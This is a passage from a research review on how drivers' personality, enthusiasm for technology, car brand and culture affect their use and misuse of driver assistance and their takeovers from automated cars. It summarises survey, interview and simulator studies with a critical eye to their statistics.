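| Conscientiousness | −0.03 | −0.17 | 0.08 |
| Extraversion | 0.19 | 0.06 | −0.17 |
| Agreeableness | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.23 |

A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in intention. Trust correlated 0.57 with intention. Almost all the correlations in the table are statistically significant, but with over 9,000 people, even a correlation of 0.03 is significant. Nordhoff and Lehtonen conclude that designing cars around their customers' personalities may do little for trust or acceptance.

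The last column comes closest to measuring intended misuse. It is based on whether people agreed that they would not want to monitor the car while it was in control, and would not want to stop what they were doing when it asked them to take over. Drivers are allowed to stop monitoring a car with conditional automation, but carrying on with something else after it asks them to take over would be dangerous. Neurotic people trusted the car least and were also the least willing to stay engaged, although Nordhoff and Lehtonen had predicted that they would want to stay more involved.

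I wouldn't make much of this pattern. The two statements about engagement and the two that measured trust were all worded negatively, and some people tend to agree with whatever a survey states. They would agree that they get nervous easily, that they are suspicious of the car and that they wouldn't want to monitor it, which would produce the same pattern. The survey measured neuroticism with only the statement about getting nervous, because the two statements meant for each trait did not fit together well enough to combine.

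### Personality and the response to a takeover request

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time*, report that Huang and colleagues found somewhat shorter takeover times among extraverts. The review does not give the size of the difference or the number of drivers. Extraverts may be quicker to act. But in the nine-country survey they were among the less willing to stay engaged, so a fast response to an alarm is weak evidence of how closely a person watches the road beforehand.

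Fast responses aren't always good. In an experiment with two-stage warnings, with 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds between stages, neurotic drivers tended to take over as soon as they received the warning, before they understood the situation, while calmer drivers first judged whether they knew enough to take over.

In *Towards Safer Automated Driving*, Kim and Jo (2026) tried to identify drivers who need more than 4 seconds to take over. Their 46 participants were texting, drinking or watching traffic in a simulator when the takeover request came. Participants also answered 16 questions about risky driving, several of which resemble sensation-seeking items, such as whether going faster feels more pleasant. Their scores on these questions did not correlate with takeover time. Takeovers were slower when drivers were older, doing a side task or looking away from the road.

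Kim and Jo's model classified drivers correctly 77% of the time, and including the answers about risky driving made it more robust. They attribute this to the combined effect of many weak signals. But as in the experiment by Liang, Kästle and colleagues, the model may have used the answers to recognise individual drivers, if the same drivers appeared in both the training and test data.

The effect of a driver's personality may depend on how the car speaks. In a simulator experiment with 49 people, response times and takeover performance depended on whether the style of a spoken request matched the driver's tendency to be dominant or submissive. A trait may therefore seem to slow drivers' responses with one voice but not with another, and results from a single alarm may not apply to other cars.

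### Intention, use and misuse

A trait can predict what people say they will do without predicting what they do, and the reverse.

| Outcome | Trait | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention to use | Higher with sensation seeking in driving | *Intention to use a fully automated car*, 421 drivers |
| Stated intention to use | Slightly higher with openness, extraversion and agreeableness | Nordhoff and Lehtonen, 9,339 drivers |
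| Observed use | Lower with neuroticism | Halama and colleagues, 38 drivers |
| Attention given to an assigned task | Higher with sensation seeking | Rudin-Brown and Parker, 18 drivers |
| Unnecessary takeover in fog | Earlier with sensation seeking and impulsivity | Simulator experiment, 46 drivers |
| Slow response to a failure | More likely with an external locus of control | Rudin-Brown and Parker, 18 drivers |

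Neuroticism was almost unrelated to intention to use automation among 9,339 people, but it was the only Big Five trait related to actual use among the 38 people in Halama's study. The two studies concerned different levels of automation, but the results may also differ because some nervous people like the idea of an automated car and become uneasy once it starts to steer.

None of the rows in the table describes people misusing driver assistance in their own cars. Misuse is hard to count because researchers have not agreed on a definition. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* reports signs of possible misuse in everyday driving, but leaves a working definition to future research. Misuse might include any three-second glance at a phone, only repeated glances of that length, or only those on a road the system was not built for, and a trait could predict one of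 these but not the others.

Recent studies of everyday driving provide the behavioural data that personality research lacks. *Inside the Driver's Mind* (2025) sorts the use of assistance in 55,864 vehicles into six profiles, based on 232,849 drives in January 2022. That is only about four drives per vehicle, and a profile may combine several members of a family. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed only 14 people, but in much more detail, through their first month with Autopilot and examined what they did around the car's attention reminders. Even if all 14 had filled in a personality questionnaire, the study would probably have detected only correlations of about 0.7 or stronger.

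An analysis of two sets of naturalistic recordings found that risky side tasks became more common after drivers' first 3 hours of using partial automation, and more common again after the next 5 hours. This increase occurred only while the system was on. Most of the experiments on personality observed people for an hour or two, which may be too short a time to see who develops bad habits.

### Is any trait good enough to act on?

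Sensation seeking is the personality trait most likely to be linked to risky use of driver assistance. In both experiments that measured it with automation, drivers who scored higher behaved more riskily, which is plausible given what the trait predicts in manual driving. The experiments also compared questionnaire scores with observed behaviour, which avoids a problem with surveys. When people report both their personality and their intentions, those who are frank about enjoying risk may also be franker about planning to misuse the car, and this alone can create a correlation.

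But the two experiments had 64 participants in total and measured different things. If researchers test eight traits (sensation seeking, locus of control, impulsivity and the Big Five) against one outcome, and the traits are unrelated to each other, they have about a one in three chance of finding at least one significant result even when no trait matters. The chance is higher with several outcomes. Null results are also less likely to appear in an abstract.

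Even a well-established link would be of little use for picking out individuals. Suppose that 10% of drivers regularly misuse the system, and that sensation seeking correlates 0.3 with the tendency to do so. If a carmaker gave the questionnaire to 1,000 buyers and flagged the 100 with the highest scores, the result would be roughly this (assuming that both the scores and the tendency follow bell curves):

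| | Would misuse | Would not misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 22 | 78 |
| Not flagged | 78 | 822 |

The flagged buyers would be more than twice as likely as average to misuse the system, which is of interest to researchers. But most of them would not misuse it, and 78 of every 100 buyers who would misuse it would not be flagged. Buyers would also soon learn which answers to give to avoid being flagged. On this evidence, I don't think any personality trait should affect who may use driver assistance or how strictly the car supervises them.

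As with cognitive tests, training is a safer use of the results. A course might include scenarios with a driver stuck behind a lorry in fog and a driver reading messages, since sensation seekers may be tempted by both situations.

To find out whether sensation seeking predicts real misuse, researchers would need to give drivers the questionnaire before they get the car and then record their driving for several months. Testing all eight traits against one measure of misuse would require about 140 drivers for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3. If the researchers chose in advance to test only sensation seeking, 85 would be enough.

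## Technology enthusiasts and owners who test the limits

Some owners treat driver assistance as a hobby. They try it on unfamiliar roads, read the release notes for each software update and watch videos of other people's drives. These owners were often among the first to buy partial automation, so they have strongly influenced what researchers know about its everyday use.

### What technology affinity means

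Franke, Attig and Wessel, in *A Personal Resource for Technology Interaction*, define technology affinity as the tendency to engage actively and intensively with technology. They link it to the need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys hard thinking. On their scale, people rate nine statements about, for example, whether they like trying out the functions of a new system or only want to know the basics. In studies with more than 1,500 people, the answers were consistent enough to treat as one score, and high scorers reported more success in learning to use technical systems and solving technical problems.

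The scale measures what people like doing with a device, not whether they like cars or approve of automation. A motor racing fan may never open the settings menu, and a programmer may score high but still distrust the car because they know how often software fails.

Affinity for technology could make drivers supervise the system better or worse. An owner who tries every function is more likely to discover that lane centring fails on tight bends, but has to use it on tight bends to find out. Enthusiasts probably use the system for more hours, and they may forgive mistakes that would make another owner stop using it permanently.

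Interviews with Volvo employees suggest that the keenest users of driver assistance don't always use it wisely. *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Mason, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Novakazi and colleagues chose employees by how much they used driver assistance, then identified three kinds of user. "Skeptics" found the system unreliable and left it off. "Conscious users" used it where they expected it to work. "Enthusiasts" used it as often as possible, sometimes in ways Volvo had not intended, and trusted it too much. Because these groups partly describe behaviour, they can't be used to predict whether a person who loves technology will become a conscious user or an enthusiast.

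### Two Tesla systems, one group of drivers

For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 people for an average of 78 minutes each between February and June 2022. Respondents used Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation for motorways, and 82% also had FSD Beta, test software that extended the assistance to city streets. FSD Beta was still a Level 2 system, despite its name.

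The respondents were 43 years old on average, 91% were men and 30% were engineers. They had used Autopilot for an average of 27 months and FSD Beta for eight months, far longer than the hour or two that most experiments last. The table shows how many of them mentioned each theme. A dash means the researchers gave no count.

| What respondents described | With Autopilot | With FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
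| Less work than manual driving | 73 | – |
| More work than manual driving | – | 25 |
| Less stress | 33 | – |
| More stress | – | 19 |
| Steering with one hand | 63 | 31 |
| Use on roads outside the system's intended range | 48 | – |
| Eyes off the road | 46 | – |
| Overreliance, for example when tired or distracted | 22 | – |
| Hands off for longer than the system allows | 21 | 2 |
| Mind wandering or nodding off | 15 | – |

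Some drivers gave alarming accounts. One had driven 44 miles on a freeway without looking up. Another worked on a laptop along a country road until the car entered a small town, where the speed limit dropped and a police officer pulled them over. A third ran over a large block of polystyrene that they had not noticed and the car had not detected. Another said that Autopilot was useful after drinking too much. Several had deliberately fooled the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel.

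The same people found FSD Beta hard work. They compared supervising it to sitting beside a teenage learner or a drunk toddler. One respondent took over 43 times on an 11-mile round trip, about once every quarter mile. Others switched it off when they wanted a drive that required less thought.

The stress had a benefit, because 31 respondents said they were readier to take over from FSD Beta than from Autopilot. One person took their eyes off the road for a couple of minutes at a time with Autopilot, but described giving FSD Beta "200% attention". The number of mistakes each system made probably explains the difference, although the roads also differed, and city streets give a driver more to watch than an empty motorway. A fixed trait can't explain it, because the same driver supervised both systems.

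If so, drivers may watch less closely as the software improves. Autopilot users said they had relaxed after months of reliable performance, and owners of a better version of FSD could do the same long before it is safe to leave unsupervised. The respondents' stress in 2022 is therefore a poor guide to how people supervise later versions.

Experience with one kind of system error can also leave drivers less prepared for another. Both systems sometimes braked for no reason, so respondents said they held their right foot over the accelerator rather than the brake. This is a sensible response to the error they met most often, but it would delay their braking if the car failed to detect a stopped lorry.

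### Knowing the limits and ignoring them

Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, analysed the same interviews and found that most of these owners understood the system. Ninety per cent knew that Autopilot requires hands on the wheel, and 79% knew that it does not make the car autonomous. Yet 75% agreed that Autopilot had no safety issues. Ninety-three per cent trusted Autopilot and nobody distrusted it, whereas 42% trusted FSD Beta and 36% distrusted it.

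Nordhoff and Hagenzieker conclude that understanding the system correctly did not prevent misuse. One respondent admitted to holding the wheel on motorways only to "appease the system". In the training experiment by Wang and colleagues, however, novices who learned about a system's limits looked back at the road sooner. Those novices had never used driver assistance, while the Tesla owners had two years of mostly uneventful driving to weigh against the warnings, so knowledge may help more before habits form than after.

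Technical expertise seems to have made some owners more cautious at first. Several said that software always has faults, so they would never trust it completely. What owners learned by testing the car, such as how it handled a difficult junction, could also go out of date, because Tesla's updates sometimes broke functions that had worked before.

Some respondents enjoyed finding the system's faults. One used an app to pick random addresses around town and spent evenings letting the car drive between them, looking for situations it couldn't handle. An engineer joked about not caring if the car drove off a cliff, because testing such systems was so enjoyable. Drivers hunting for mistakes are probably watching closely, so this may be safer than answering emails on a familiar motorway. But they also take the car to the places where it is most likely to fail.

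### What the interviews can show

Long interviews are a good way to uncover behaviour that researchers hadn't thought to ask about, and the reasons for it. If 3% of owners do something, a random sample of 103 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. So the dangerous habits that the interviews turned up could still be rare.

This sample was also far from random. Nordhoff and colleagues recruited through owners' forums and social media. Tesla had already selected the FSD Beta users, starting with people such as YouTubers and presidents of owners' clubs, then adding drivers who scored highly on its measure of safe driving. Keen early owners may take more risks than other drivers and talk about them more freely. But the safety score should favour careful drivers, and some people will hide their worst habits from an interviewer on a video call, so we can't tell whether the counts in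 the table are too high or too low.

The interviews are also weak evidence that Autopilot caused the bad habits. One respondent who replied to emails for 15 to 20 seconds at a time had previously read an entire newspaper on a phone while driving a Honda Civic. Without records of how respondents drove before they owned a Tesla, it is impossible to tell how many already had these habits. The researchers also didn't use the technology affinity scale, so they couldn't compare the more enthusiastic owners with the less enthusiastic.

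### Owners of three brands

In 2021, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, surveyed about 200 regular users each of Super Cruise, Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist, allowing a comparison between brands. General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads and uses a camera to check where they look. Autopilot and the surveyed version of Nissan and Infiniti's ProPILOT Assist require hands on the wheel.

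*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports how many owners did various things at least sometimes. Each cell of the table gives the figure for driving with the system off, then the figure for driving with it on.

| Activity | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 14% → 49% | 10% → 19% | 18% → 44% |
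| Looking away for more than a few seconds | 12% → 54% | 10% → 22% | 19% → 44% |
| Watching videos | 4% → 5% | 4% → 9% | 8% → 20% |
| Reading a book, magazine or newspaper | 3% → 3% | 4% → 6% | 5% → 18% |
| Sleeping | 2% → 3% | 2% → 3% | 6% → 10% |

The researchers also asked whether owners felt comfortable letting the system drive while they weren't watching the road. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said yes, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist users. With about 200 people per group, the gap between 53% and 12% is too large to be due to chance.

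The sleeping figures give reason to distrust some of the smaller differences. Six percent of Autopilot owners said they sometimes sleep while driving without any assistance, which is hard to believe, so a few people probably answered carelessly. Two-thirds of the Autopilot group answered online, compared with a tenth of the Super Cruise group, whom the researchers mostly reached by phone. Half the Autopilot group also said they owned a Model X, although Tesla has sold far more of the cheaper Model 3. Careless answers could account for much of the apparent reading at the wheel, but not for the 44% who texted.

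Nearly half of Autopilot users (48%) had also needed to intervene suddenly because the car did something unexpected, compared with 25% of Super Cruise users and 23% of ProPILOT Assist users. Autopilot users had owned their cars longest, which gave them more time to encounter such behavior. As a group, they still felt much more comfortable not watching the road than ProPILOT Assist users did. This would be expected if enthusiasts forgive errors, but Mueller and colleagues don't report whether the people who had been surprised were the same ones who felt comfortable.

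### Buyers, design or marketing?

These groups of owners differ in gender and age, which could affect their habits. About 70% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users were men, compared with 52% of ProPILOT Assist users. At least 61% of Super Cruise users were 55 or older, compared with 31% of Autopilot users.

With the system off, 14% of Super Cruise owners texted at the wheel, close to the figures for the other brands. The large gap appeared only with the system on, which suggests that Super Cruise doesn't simply attract people who already text while driving. The owners' age also doesn't fit the stereotype of a young enthusiast taking risks with a new gadget. Buyers of different brands could still differ in how they respond to automation, which manual driving would not reveal. Mueller and colleagues accept that their survey can't separate the effects of the drivers from those of the design.

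Marketing may have contributed. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) cites Super Cruise commercials in which drivers clap along to a song, and the name "Autopilot", which calls to mind the systems that fly airliners. It contrasts that name with "ProPILOT Assist", which presents the system as help for the driver rather than a replacement.

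Super Cruise users were the most willing to stop watching the road, followed by Autopilot users and then ProPILOT Assist users. The systems' names may help to explain the difference between the last two groups. For Super Cruise users, being allowed to drive hands-free and seeing advertisements that celebrate it seem more likely causes, since IIHS objects to that system's commercials but not to its name.

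Some evidence suggests that steering design also affects whether drivers take the wheel. With ProPILOT Assist and Ford's BlueCruise, drivers can nudge the car to one side of the lane while the lane centring stays on. In Super Cruise and Autopilot, the lane centring stops when the driver steers. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey in which 1,260 regular users of these four systems watched videos of a car overtaking a pickup and trailer that were touching the lane line. Owners of the two systems that allow shared steering were 40% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely when the pickup had been weaving. The groups hardly differed when the road was empty.

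Each side of this comparison includes one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel, so being allowed to let go of the wheel is unlikely to explain the result. Owners also tended to believe that their lane centring stayed on when they steered, whether or not it did. Design may therefore affect habits without owners noticing. But the comparison covered only two brands on each side, owners had chosen their own cars, and they reported only what they would do.

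For a stronger test, researchers could lend Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist cars at random to people who own neither, then compare their gaze after a few weeks. If the difference between brands remained, differences between buyers could not explain it. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) already reports four-week observations of volunteers in cars with partial automation, and an earlier sample was more disengaged from driving later in the trial. People evidently can become less attentive without owning the car or having paid for the feature.

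### When the feature comes as standard

Early owners often paid extra for driver assistance or chose the car because of it. As carmakers fit it to more models, more people will get it without having looked for it. These people may differ from early owners, and ordinary research studies may not represent them well either. In *ATI-S*, Wessel, Attig and Franke warn that people who volunteer for studies of technology probably have a higher technology affinity than its intended users, and offer a very short version of a technology affinity scale so that researchers can check.

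Used cars make up about 70% of US passenger vehicle sales, and studying their buyers is one way to look beyond first owners. In August and September 2025, Mason and colleagues surveyed 3,466 American drivers about adaptive cruise control and lane centring. The sample included people who had bought new or used cars and people who had borrowed or rented one.

Buyers of new and used cars used the systems about equally often and had similar attitudes to them. New-car buyers thought they understood the systems better, but the two groups scored about the same on 28 true-or-false questions, and both had gaps in their knowledge. Fewer than one in six buyers in either group recalled the seller explaining what the systems need to work or when they might fail. Nearly three-quarters had tried to learn about their adaptive cruise control, mostly by driving with it or reading the manual. Ordinary owners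 therefore also test the systems' limits, often because nobody has explained those limits to them.

Most of the cars that people borrowed or rented also had these systems, and a majority of their drivers used them. Few had received any explanation of how the systems worked. A renter may be using an unfamiliar system on an unfamiliar road for only a day or two, which leaves little time to learn where it fails.

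These results suggest that the difference between first and later owners may be smaller than feared. However, the respondents came from an online survey platform and had to report recently driving a car with one of the systems to take part. Mason and colleagues also removed 254 people who turned out to be unfamiliar with the systems. This excluded the owners who differ most from enthusiasts, those who don't know what their car can do. Mason and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which an average of 19% of new buyers and 29% of used buyers did not know that their car had a given assistance feature.

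Early owners differ from the average driver, which can also distort crash statistics. Suppose the average driver has two crashes per million kilometres, and early owners have only one when driving manually, perhaps because they are middle-aged and drive mostly on motorways. If driver assistance raises their crash rate by 25%, they have 1.25 crashes per million kilometres with it on. That looks like a 38% reduction compared with the average driver, even though the system has made its users less safe.

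Comparing the same owners on the same roads, with the system on and off, would remove most of this error, but the result would apply only to those owners. Later owners might be safer with the system because they use it less and stop using it after one fright, or less safe because they know less about when it fails. The choice of road also makes a large difference. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker cite an analysis by Goodall in which partial automation improved the crash rate by only 10% over simpler assistance, after Goodall adjusted for how much of the driving was on freeways.

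## Differences between countries and cultures

Drivers in different countries may supervise driver assistance differently, but culture is only one possible reason. Drivers in Turkey and Sweden, for example, may have different beliefs about machines. They also face different traffic and laws, and have different cars to choose from.

### Why a country could matter

Culture (shared values, beliefs and habits) could affect takeovers through general attitudes to technology or through driving norms. Where people routinely squeeze into small gaps, a driver may lose patience with a car that waits and take over. *Cross-cultural differences in the acceptance of decisions of automated vehicles* describes an online experiment on such norms in China, Germany, Japan and the United States. Participants read four short stories in which an automated car either overtook or stayed in its lane, and hindered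 another driver a lot or a little. Their acceptance of the car's behaviour depended on both its decision and their cultural background.

Other national differences have little to do with culture. A driver who is liable for any crash has a stronger reason to watch the road. Advertisers may promise more in one country than in another. The systems on sale also differ. In the IIHS survey, Super Cruise users were far more comfortable not watching the road than ProPILOT Assist users, so two countries with identical drivers could look very different if most people in one bought Super Cruise and most people in the other bought ProPILOT Assist. Average takeover times also differed between manufacturers in the real-car reports that Liang and colleagues reviewed.

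Trust in car brands might also contribute to differences between countries. In *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, 206 Japanese drivers rated Japanese, German, American and Swedish car brands and how far they would trust each brand's fully automated cars. If trust in a brand carries over to its automation, countries with different favourite brands could differ in their trust in automation for that reason alone.

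### What drivers say they would do

An early international survey, by Kyriakidis, Happee and de Winter in 2015, had about 5,000 respondents from 109 countries, an average of only about 46 per country. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (Saravanos, 2026) reports that the survey found large differences between countries and widespread worries about safety, legal liability and misuse of software.

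The European project L3Pilot later surveyed 18,631 drivers, over 1,000 in each of 17 countries. Louw, Madigan and colleagues (2021) analysed all the responses in *Drivers’ Intentions to Use Different Functionalities of Conditionally Automated Cars*. Each driver read a description of conditional automation, then rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they planned to use one version of it once it was available. The four versions were for motorways, traffic jams, city streets and parking.

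Intention was highest in the countries with the lowest gross domestic product (GDP) and the highest rates of road deaths, and lowest in rich countries with safe roads. People who see many crashes may reasonably expect more from automation. But GDP and road deaths go together, so 17 countries are too few to separate their effects, and there are less interesting explanations:

- Respondents came from online panels. In a poorer country, panel members may be unusually wealthy and keen on technology compared with other drivers.
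- The researchers surveyed nine countries, most of them rich, in spring 2019. They surveyed the other eight, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa, in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic was spreading.
- People in some countries may be readier to agree with any statement.

Saravanos reanalysed nearly all of these answers in a single model, without comparing countries. Expecting the car to be useful was the strongest direct predictor of intention (a standardised coefficient of 0.38), followed by expecting other people to approve (0.33). The coefficients for age, gender and experience with driver assistance were all 0.03 or smaller. But Louw and colleagues found that the effects of age, gender and experience varied widely between countries, so a pooled coefficient near zero could hide opposite effects in different countries. The survey's scales for usefulness and intention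 were also almost indistinguishable, scoring 0.97 on a measure where 1 means that two scales can't be told apart.

Tolbert and Nojoumian (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Expectations From Self-Driving Cars*, report a newer survey, but its samples are small. They asked 57 questions of 52 people in the United States, 64 in Germany and 41 in Panama. With these sample sizes, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two countries only if the difference is at least about half a standard deviation. Even if the countries didn't differ, about three of the 57 questions would show a significant difference between any two of them by chance.

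### When the same score means different things

Suppose German and Brazilian drivers answer the same trust questionnaire, and the Brazilians score 0.4 points higher on a 5-point scale. The Brazilians may trust automation more, the Portuguese word for "trust" may be weaker than the German one, or Brazilians may be more reluctant to disagree with survey statements. Researchers can test for some of these problems by checking measurement invariance, which means that a scale works the same way in each group.

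A simple model of a person's answer to one question is

answer = a + b × trust + error

Here *a* is the answer that someone with a trust level of zero would typically give, and *b* is how strongly the question reflects trust. There are three levels of invariance, each stricter than the last:

- Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in each country.
- Metric invariance means that each question also has the same *b* everywhere, so that one extra unit of trust changes the answer equally. Researchers can then compare how strongly trust is related to something else.
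- Scalar invariance means that each question has the same *a* as well. Only then can they compare average scores.

If Brazilians add 0.4 to every answer out of politeness, *a* is 0.4 higher in Brazil, and its average differs from Germany's even if trust is the same in both countries. Correlations within Brazil don't change, because everyone's score moves by the same amount. So a scale can be good for finding out which Brazilians trust automation most but useless for ranking Brazil against Germany. The statistical test can't detect a habit that shifts the answers to every question equally, because the shift looks exactly like a real difference in trust. Researchers can reduce this problem by wording half the questions negatively, so that a habit of agreeing cancels out.

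Careful translation doesn't establish measurement invariance, meaning that a questionnaire measures the same thing in each country. L3Pilot had its questionnaire professionally translated and tested it before launch, but the usual test of invariance needs several questions about the same thing, and Louw and colleagues used a single question about intention. Saravanos used several questions per scale but left the test to future research.

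Chien and colleagues went further than most by developing their scale of trust in automation with samples from the United States, Taiwan and Turkey, including 773 people for the part on general trust. Chien (2016), in *The Influence of Cultural Factors on Trust in Automation*, concludes that the scale measures trust effectively across cultures. This makes it more likely that the questions belong together in each country, but they can do so without scalar invariance, which is needed to compare averages.

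### Trust and checking in three countries

Chien, Lewis and colleagues, in *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, used this scale with 120 students in each of three countries, chosen to represent different types of culture. In "dignity" cultures (the United States), people are supposed to trust others until they have a reason not to. In "face" cultures (Taiwan), stable hierarchies and institutions regulate behaviour, so people can deal with each other without much trust. In "honour" cultures (Turkey), people protect themselves and are slow to trust.

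The students directed five simulated drones, a task that shares little with driving except the need to decide when to check a machine's work. An automated aid marked possible targets in low-quality images and was right either 80% or 60% of the time. Before accepting its output, students could wait three seconds for a sharper image.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trust (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
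| – in how well automation performs | 3.58 | 3.77 | 3.53 |
| – in how it works | 4.02 | 3.82 | 3.07 |
| – in the context of the task | 3.46 | 2.86 | 3.18 |
| Checks per target | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 80% | 76% |

American students scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than Turkish students on general trust, which is a fairly large gap. Even so, a randomly chosen American student would score higher than a randomly chosen Turkish student only about 70% of the time, and country accounts for about 8% of all the variation in trust. The ranking of countries also depends on the part of the scale, since Taiwanese students scored highest on performance and lowest on the context of the task.

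Turkish students trusted automation least but also checked it least, the opposite of what would be expected if low trust made people check more. A safety engineer who used only the trust scores would therefore have misidentified the country where students checked least. The statistics for checking treat each student's two sessions as if they came from different people, which overstates the certainty, but the difference would probably remain after correcting for this.

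Chien, Lewis and colleagues report the other half of the experiment, in which the automation suggested new routes for drones that were about to collide, in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*. When it gave no reason, Taiwanese students accepted an average of 11.25 new routes, about twice as many as the Americans and Turks (5.47). When it also highlighted the danger on the map, the Taiwanese students accepted an average of 14.67 and the Americans and Turks 13.18. Showing people the reason for a new route removed most of the national difference, which is more useful for a designer to know than the ranking of countries.

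Without the highlighting, trust in the system explained about 20% of the variation in how often Turkish students accepted a route and 7% among Americans, but had no significant effect among Taiwanese students. The difference between the Turkish correlation (0.44) and the Taiwanese one (0.17) is not significant, and each figure is based on 30 students, so these results don't establish that trust guides behaviour in some cultures and not in others.

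Chien and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have differed in more than culture. The Americans studied information science, while the others studied business. The Turkish students also used computers less, for about 18 hours a week compared with 25 for the Americans and 31 for the Taiwanese, which might partly explain their lower accuracy.

### What a survey in one city can show

In *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2021) surveyed 277 drivers who were waiting at car service shops in Hefei in late 2018. None had used conditional automation, so they first watched a 28-second video of an automated car, which showed it handling two dangerous situations well. They then rated how willing they would be to take over in various circumstances.

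Drivers' willingness to take over, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 4.08 in bad weather, 3.80 in difficult road conditions such as construction sites, 2.99 when the driver was in a negative state such as being upset, and 2.68 when the driver was in a good mood. Higher scores mean greater willingness. (Feng and colleagues say the opposite, but the averages for single questions show that they reversed the scale before calculating these figures.) Drivers who trusted automated cars more were less willing to take over in bad weather (a correlation of −0.32) and in difficult road conditions (−0.25), but trust made no significant difference when they were in a negative state.

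These findings about differences between drivers in Hefei show that the link between trust and reluctance to take over is not confined to Western samples. There is no comparison group, so we can't tell whether Chinese drivers are more or less willing to take over than others. The drivers also had an average age of 28 and 82% were men, so they can't represent all drivers in China.

Comparing these scores with those from a survey in another country would not solve the problem. Feng and colleagues translated an English scale of attitudes to automated driving but kept only 9 of its 12 questions, so total scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The samples would also have to be similar. In Hefei, drivers without a degree were about 0.6 standard deviations more willing to take over in a negative state than those with a bachelor's degree. That is nearly as large as the gap in general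 trust between American and Turkish students. If one country's sample were much better educated than another's, the resulting difference in scores could easily be mistaken for a cultural difference.

The survey also measures intentions, which may differ from behavior. For example, a person who says they would take over in heavy rain may be looking at a phone when the rain starts.

### Drivers from two countries in the same situation

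Very few researchers have tested drivers from different countries on the same takeover. Strle, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *Take-Over Time*, compared 18 people in Slovenia with 20 in the United States, who did tasks such as finding a contact or changing the radio station. The table shows how they responded to the takeover request, with the number who crashed in brackets.

| Response | Slovenia | United States |
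|---|---|---|
| Braked | 11 (7) | 14 (6) |
| Steered | 7 (4) | 0 |
| None | 0 | 6 (6) |
| Total | 18 (11) | 20 (12) |

About 60% of drivers crashed in each country, but the drivers responded differently to the request to take over. Differences as large as those for steering and for not responding would be unlikely by chance (p-values of about 0.003 and 0.02). Distraction doesn't explain these differences, because nearly two-thirds of the drivers in each country were distracted when the request came.

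Age might explain the difference between the two groups. The Slovenian drivers were 26 on average and none was over 39, while the Americans were 41 on average and half were between 46 and 57. The Slovenian group also had a higher share of men. None of the 18 Slovenian drivers failed to respond, but with so few drivers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in six.

Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Take-Over Requests and Cultural Background on Automation Trust*, had 80 German and Chinese drivers use conditional automation in a simulator. Trust rose with experience in both groups, and takeover requests lowered it only temporarily. The Chinese drivers reported more mistrust, but drivers' reported trust was unrelated to their behavior, so we can't infer whether Chinese drivers would watch the road more. If the questionnaire measured mistrust by agreement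 with negative statements, as many do, a habit of agreeing with statements could also have raised the Chinese drivers' scores.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues matched their samples more closely in *A cross-cultural analysis of driving behavior under critical situations*. They compared 20 Chinese and 21 German drivers, all young male students, which removes most of the differences in age, sex and education. However, they studied how drivers avoid pedestrians and other vulnerable road users rather than how drivers take over from automation.

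There is even less evidence on monitoring. None of these studies compared how closely drivers in different countries watch the road while using partial automation in everyday traffic, although this is the kind of automation most owners have.

### Safety rules built on a few countries

International vehicle rules apply the same requirements in many countries, but the research behind them covers far fewer countries. Louw and colleagues note that low-income countries are under-represented in research on conditional automation, even though they have a disproportionate share of road deaths. Chien and colleagues say that almost all studies of trust in automation used Western samples, mainly American.

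Countries could still share the same rules. If the 8% figure for trust is typical, people differ much more within countries than between them, so a rule that protects the least attentive drivers in one country should protect many of the least attentive drivers elsewhere. A rule designed around one country's average driver would be less likely to work in other countries. Regulators also have no good reason to relax a requirement for a country because its drivers say they distrust automation, since the Turkish students also said they distrusted it but checked least.

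Researchers would need to run the same takeovers in several countries to find out whether behaviour differs, with drivers matched for age, mileage and experience with assistance. They would need about 175 people per country for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Including people who learned to drive in one country and now live in another would help to separate the effect of culture from the effects of roads, laws and cars. If drivers who moved from Turkey to Germany years ago supervise a car the same way as other drivers in Germany, culture probably matters less than those other factors, although people who move may differ from those who stay.

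## How much takeover time to allow when drivers differ

Makers of conditional automation must decide how long before a system limit the car should ask the driver to take over. Researchers most often test a time budget of 7 seconds, which is enough for the average driver. The risk comes from takeovers that last twice as long as the average, and the same driver's takeover time may vary from trip to trip.

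### What the average leaves out

Gold tested his formula on a new group of drivers, whose takeover times averaged 2.54 seconds over 88 takeovers on an empty road, with a standard deviation of 0.82 seconds. Two of the 88 takeovers ended in a crash, even though the average was more than three seconds shorter than the 6-second time budget.

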